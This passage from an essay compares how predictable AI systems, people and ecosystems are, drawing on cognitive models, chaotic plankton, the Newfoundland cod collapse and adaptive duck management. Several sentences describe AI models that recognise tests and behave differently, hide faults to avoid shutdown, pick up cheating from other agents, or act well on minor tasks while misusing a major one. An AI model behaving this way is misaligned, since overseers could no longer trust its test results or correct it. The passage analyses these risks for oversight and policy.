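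Critics also question how Centaur behaves when it has no human choices to follow. Suppose a participant picks the left machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right machine 50 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it would never switch machines if it played by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Centaur played such a game by itself, it never switched in some runs. In another game, Centaur's makers had found that its overall score resembled people's, but Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more rounds left. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues also found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers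 Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

Binz and Schulz, two of Centaur's makers, have since built a model with about 100,000 times fewer parameters, based on a few established principles of memory and learning. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), they report that it predicted people's choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. When they ran it through experiments on its own, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that psychologists had found in people. Some of its failures involved tasks that require knowledge from outside the laboratory, such as what words mean.

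How predictable people are therefore depends on the setting. In an experiment, they choose between two buttons under fixed rules in a short session, whereas between ages nine and fifteen they live in an open world. So any ranking of people and AI by predictability has to specify the setting and what is being forecast. OpenAI's forecasts of how often a chatbot misbehaves were fairly accurate, but these were also group rates, and they are little help in predicting what one agent will do over a month with access to a company's computers.

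### Plankton, ticks and forests

Ecosystems can be unpredictable even when nothing from outside disturbs them. Researchers kept a community of plankton from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank under constant conditions, yet the numbers of each species rose and fell by factors of a thousand or more. In 2008, Elisa Benincà and colleagues reported that these changes were chaotic and that nobody could predict them more than 15 to 30 days ahead.

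According to *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, the experiment lasted about eight years and produced 690 samples. In the short term, a neural network's predictions had an r² of 0.70 to 0.90, a measure similar to the one in the Fragile Families Challenge. The smallest organisms were predictable only for short periods, and some of the larger ones for longer. *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings* cites evidence that chaos is also widespread in plankton records from lakes and seas. Still, we know without any forecast that the plankton in the tank could never outgrow its supply of light and nutrients.

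Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011), in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*, distinguish realized predictability, which ecologists achieve with the models they have, from intrinsic predictability, which they could achieve with the best possible model. More data and better models can close the gap but cannot raise the intrinsic limit. Beckage and colleagues think this limit is low for most ecosystems because they are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can find an ecosystem's future state faster than the ecosystem reaches it. Astronomers can compute directly where the Earth will be in a million years, but ecologists, they argue, may have to introduce a foreign plant to a meadow and wait to find out whether it takes over.

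Beckage and colleagues give reasons similar to those of Landgrebe and Smith. Nobody can list in advance which features of the environment will matter to a species, interactions multiply as species arrive, and living things create opportunities for others, as trees did for climbing animals. Beckage and colleagues compare this to predicting the economy a century ahead, since nobody in 1911 could have estimated the value of an internet search company. These arguments make it plausible that ecosystems are irreducible but don't prove it. Pennekamp (2017) contrasts their view with work by ecologists who report precise and reliable predictions from models of the underlying mechanisms.

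Beckage and colleagues accept that averages may be predictable when details are not. An ecologist who can't predict which tree will fill a gap in the canopy may still predict the forest's rough mix of species. They also show how a coarse description can work in a simple computer model, a row of cells, each black or white. At each step, a white cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbors is black, and a black cell stays black only if both neighbors are black. The patterns soon look irregular.

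We can still prove that long blocks of black cells shrink. Each one loses a cell at both ends at every step, and no new block of three or more can form, because three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row. So if the longest block has 1,001 cells, it will have 801 after 100 steps, and after 500 steps no block of three or more will be left. We can make this forecast without computing the steps in between, but it doesn't cover the smaller patterns.

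Ecologists have begun to test forecasts publicly. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* analyzes a challenge in which participants forecast the temperature and oxygen content of seven American lakes up to 30 days ahead. It compares their models with simple baselines, because a complicated model is worth using only if it predicts better than they do. In another part of the challenge, a participant forecast tick numbers at various sites from past counts alone. According to the National Ecological Observatory Network, which supplied the data, his forecast did reasonably well where tick numbers were fairly stable but missed the drastic changes at other sites.

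Forecasts about people and AI have the same weakness. In the Fragile Families Challenge, eviction predictions were least accurate for the families who were evicted. Meteorologists call a forecaster's advantage over a simple baseline "skill". In Cantrell and colleagues' tests, the median skill was 0.01 on the R² scale. OpenAI's forecasts for one of its models were also no better overall than assuming nothing would change. A forecast of no change can look accurate for years, but safety often depends on noticing when it fails.

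### How a model misled the cod fishery

The collapse of the cod off Newfoundland shows what can happen when people manage an ecosystem with a model they trust too much. After Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977, government scientists expected the cod to recover from decades of heavy fishing by foreign fleets. Each year they estimated the size of the stock, and the government set a quota intended to take about a fifth of it.

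The estimates of the cod stock relied partly on how much fish the trawlers caught per hour, which stayed high through most of the 1980s. But cod gather in dense groups, and the crews were good at finding them. If the number of fish and the area they occupy both fall by half, a net dragged through that area catches as much as before. Fishermen who set traps near the shore complained that their catches were shrinking. In 1989, the scientists revised their calculations and concluded that they had overestimated the stock by a factor of about two. With an error that large, a quota meant to allow a fifth of the stock to be caught would allow about two-fifths.

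The government closed the fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. It planned a two-year closure, but the commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024, with a small quota. Some scientists also blame unusually cold water for the collapse, so the model may not have been the only cause.

The managers measured the stock and adjusted the quota every year, so they were using feedback. Their method failed because one of their main instruments gave reassuring readings just when the stock was shrinking. Companies that monitor AI face the same danger if a model behaves well mainly when it detects a test.

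The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed an alternative in the 1970s, called adaptive management. Managers admit that they have no reliable model, keep several rival ones, and treat each decision partly as an experiment. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has set the rules for hunting mallard ducks in this way since 1995. It began with four models, which differed on how much hunting reduces the population and how strongly crowding limits breeding. Every year, each model predicts the next count of ducks, and afterward the managers update its weight:

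new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the model gave to the actual count.

If two models start with equal weights and one assigned the actual count three times the probability the other did, its weight rises to 75 percent. The managers then choose the hunting rules that do best on average under the new weights.

This lets people act sensibly without a model they trust, but only if mistakes are small enough to survive, the counts are accurate, and the population recovers when hunters shoot less. Ducks meet these conditions better than cod did. The models' weights also always add up to 100 percent, so they can't show that all the models are wrong. A company that releases an AI to a few users and watches what happens depends on similar conditions, and it may have only days to respond, compared with a year for duck managers.

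### Comparing the three

The table compares an AI system such as a language model with people and ecosystems. The entries describe typical cases.

| | AI system | People | Ecosystems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | Developers can read every parameter, but they understand few of them | Brain scans and people's own accounts | Samples of a small part |
| Copying and rerunning | Exact copies, as often as testers like | Impossible | Possible only for small ones, and only roughly |
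| Length of track record | Months for each version | Decades for a person, millennia for the species | Often decades of measurements |
| Stability over time | New versions every few months | Character and abilities usually change slowly | Often stable for years, with occasional abrupt shifts |
| Reaction to being observed | May recognize a test and behave differently | Often behave better when watched | Little or none |
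| Independence of failures | Copies share the same faults | Mostly separate, except in panics or under orders | Species differ, but one loss can cause others |
| Speed | Can take thousands of actions before anyone reacts | About the same as the people supervising them | Mostly slow, from days for plankton to decades for forests |

AI is much easier to study in the first two respects. Testers can give a model the same request a thousand times, or change one word and compare the results, but nobody can rerun a surgeon's morning. The nearest equivalent in ecology is an experiment like the one in *Chaos theory discloses triggers and drivers of plankton dynamics in stable environment*, where researchers kept plankton communities in four similar tanks for 286 days. However, testers can copy only the AI, not the street or market where it acts, so a rerun is only as realistic as the simulated surroundings.

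In the other respects, AI may be harder to predict or more dangerous when a prediction fails. Some of these disadvantages could shrink if, for instance, a company left a version in service for ten years, though competition makes that unlikely. Speed is a disadvantage even for simple programs. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. A human trader could have made the same bad trades, but not nearly as many in that time.

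### Predicting others by resembling them

AI Impacts argues that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physics allows would stop matching the original after about a second. Yet friends often know what the other will say. AI Impacts explains this by proposing that people can use their own brains as rough models of each other's, a method that isn't in the table. For example, someone who wants to know how a colleague will take bad news can imagine hearing it herself. This may work better than a detailed simulation that is organized differently. It may also help people cope with one another without the mathematical models that Landgrebe and Smith think impossible.

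People's resemblance to one another also saves them from writing specifications. A manager who asks an assistant to clear a meeting room by noon doesn't need to tell him not to set off the fire alarm. She knows he wouldn't consider it, because she wouldn't, and because he would be embarrassed or lose his job. Someone instructing an AI agent can't rely on such unstated limits unless training has supplied them.

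Language models get a good deal of their resemblance to people from training on what people have written, but that resemblance may be decreasing. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Models that had only learned to continue texts became better at this from one generation to the next. Turning them into assistants made them worse at it, and the loss grew from 0.02 in one early generation of Alibaba's Qwen models to 0.16 in a recent one, measured as a fraction of the normal spread in the results. Even the larger figure is a small effect, and how well models predict people is only indirect evidence of how well people can predict models. Still, the study suggests that asking "what would I do?" is becoming a slightly worse guide to what an assistant will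 do.

The resemblance can also be misleading. A person who apologizes for a mistake usually remembers it the next day. A chatbot can apologize just as well, but it starts the next conversation exactly as it started the last one unless its makers have given it a memory or retrained it.

### Does the trust we give people carry over?

When people cannot predict someone well enough, they rely on institutions. Governments license drivers and divide power among officials, courts hold doctors liable, and employers promote people slowly. These arrangements work without a model of anyone's mind, but they depend on other facts about people. One person can do only so much harm in a day, different people mostly make different mistakes, and nearly everyone has something to lose. These facts may all be untrue of an AI that runs as millions of identical copies.

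Suppose examiners in the British driving test, which takes about 40 minutes, miss a dangerous fault in one of every 100 drivers they license. Among a million drivers, about 10,000 then have such a fault, but their faults differ and cause accidents at different times. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that examiners have missed a dangerous fault in a driving program that runs in a million cars. The expected number of cars with the fault is again 10,000, but there is a 99 percent chance that none have it and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. If the fault appears only in the first snow of the year, all the cars in a city may fail on the same morning.

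This also has an advantage. Because a single license covers a million cars, examiners can test the software far more thoroughly than they could test each human driver. The time needed for a million human driving tests would allow 76 years of continuous testing. Engineers can also correct a fault in every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers. So licensing can work for AI, and may work better than it does for people, provided that the test is much harder than a human one and the license lapses when the software changes substantially.

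Liability works less directly on AI than on people. A surgeon who operates drunk may lose her license, her savings and her freedom, but a copy of a program has no savings and may not care about being shut down. Developers might train an AI to care, but then it would have a reason to hide its faults. The company can be liable instead, which works well for ordinary accidents, because companies have money and reputations to lose. But a company worth $10 billion can pay for only 1 percent of a $1 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives its owners far too little reason to prevent one. Compulsory insurance helps up to the amount that insurers can pay.

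Banks require two signatures on large payments because two clerks are unlikely to both be dishonest. If both clerks are copies of one model, and a certain kind of false invoice deceives that model, the second signature adds no protection against it. This is true even if the copies never communicate, and agents that do communicate can also pick up cheating from one another.

Using models from two companies, or a model and a person, would be better for the bank, but two separately built models may still make the same mistakes. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams chose their own methods, yet the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Those teams all had the same data, and AI companies also train their models on much of the same text. People sometimes make the same mistakes too, as when many banks relied on the same overoptimistic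 ratings of mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.

Hospitals let a junior doctor stitch wounds before she operates on hearts, and they give her more responsibility as her record grows. An AI can build up a record much faster. A thousand copies working for eight hours gain about as many hours of experience as one person does in four years. But all that experience comes from a single day, so it can't show how the system copes with four years of changes in its surroundings, or what happens as people get used to relying on it. Slow promotion also assumes that the one promoted is the one who earned it, but a company may replace a model with a new version just as the old one has built up a good record. And an AI that can tell which tasks are important might do all the minor ones well and still misuse a major one. People sometimes do this too, as when a trusted bookkeeper steals from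 a firm after twenty years, but copies of an AI could do it at many firms at once.

### Is it a double standard to demand proof?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that people hold AI to a double standard when they demand explanations of its decisions that no human could give for their own. A similar argument applies to proof. No one has proved that any driver, judge or prime minister will act safely, and people know less about what goes on in their minds than developers know about what goes on in a neural network. Insisting on proof also harms people when the AI would do the job better. Given Waymo's record in cities, more people would have been hurt if regulators had kept its cars off the road until someone proved them safe.

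Defenders of a stricter standard for AI can answer that people already apply such a standard to each other when one person's actions could affect many others. Airline pilots, unlike cyclists, have to pass regular simulator checks, and in the United States no single officer can launch a nuclear missile alone. On this view, an AI faces stricter demands because it acts quickly and in many places at once, and because its copies fail together. Giving a program that runs in a million cars the same 40-minute driving test as a person would be a double standard because it would ignore these differences.

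The second argument is stronger, but it doesn't justify demanding proof. Medicines are a useful comparison because every pill of a given drug has the same formula, so a fault in it affects everyone who takes the drug. Regulators therefore ask for far more evidence about a new drug than about a new restaurant. They ask for trials on people like the future patients, reports of side effects after the launch, and the power to withdraw the drug. They don't ask for a complete model of the human body, and they have approved drugs whose mechanism nobody understood.

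AI is harder to predict than a drug in some ways, because an AI can recognize that it is being tested and can change after approval. These are reasons to ask for more than a drug trial when an AI has wide reach, including limits on what it is able to do. They are much weaker reasons for a single slow delivery robot under supervision, which it may be reasonable to trust about as much as a courier in her first week.
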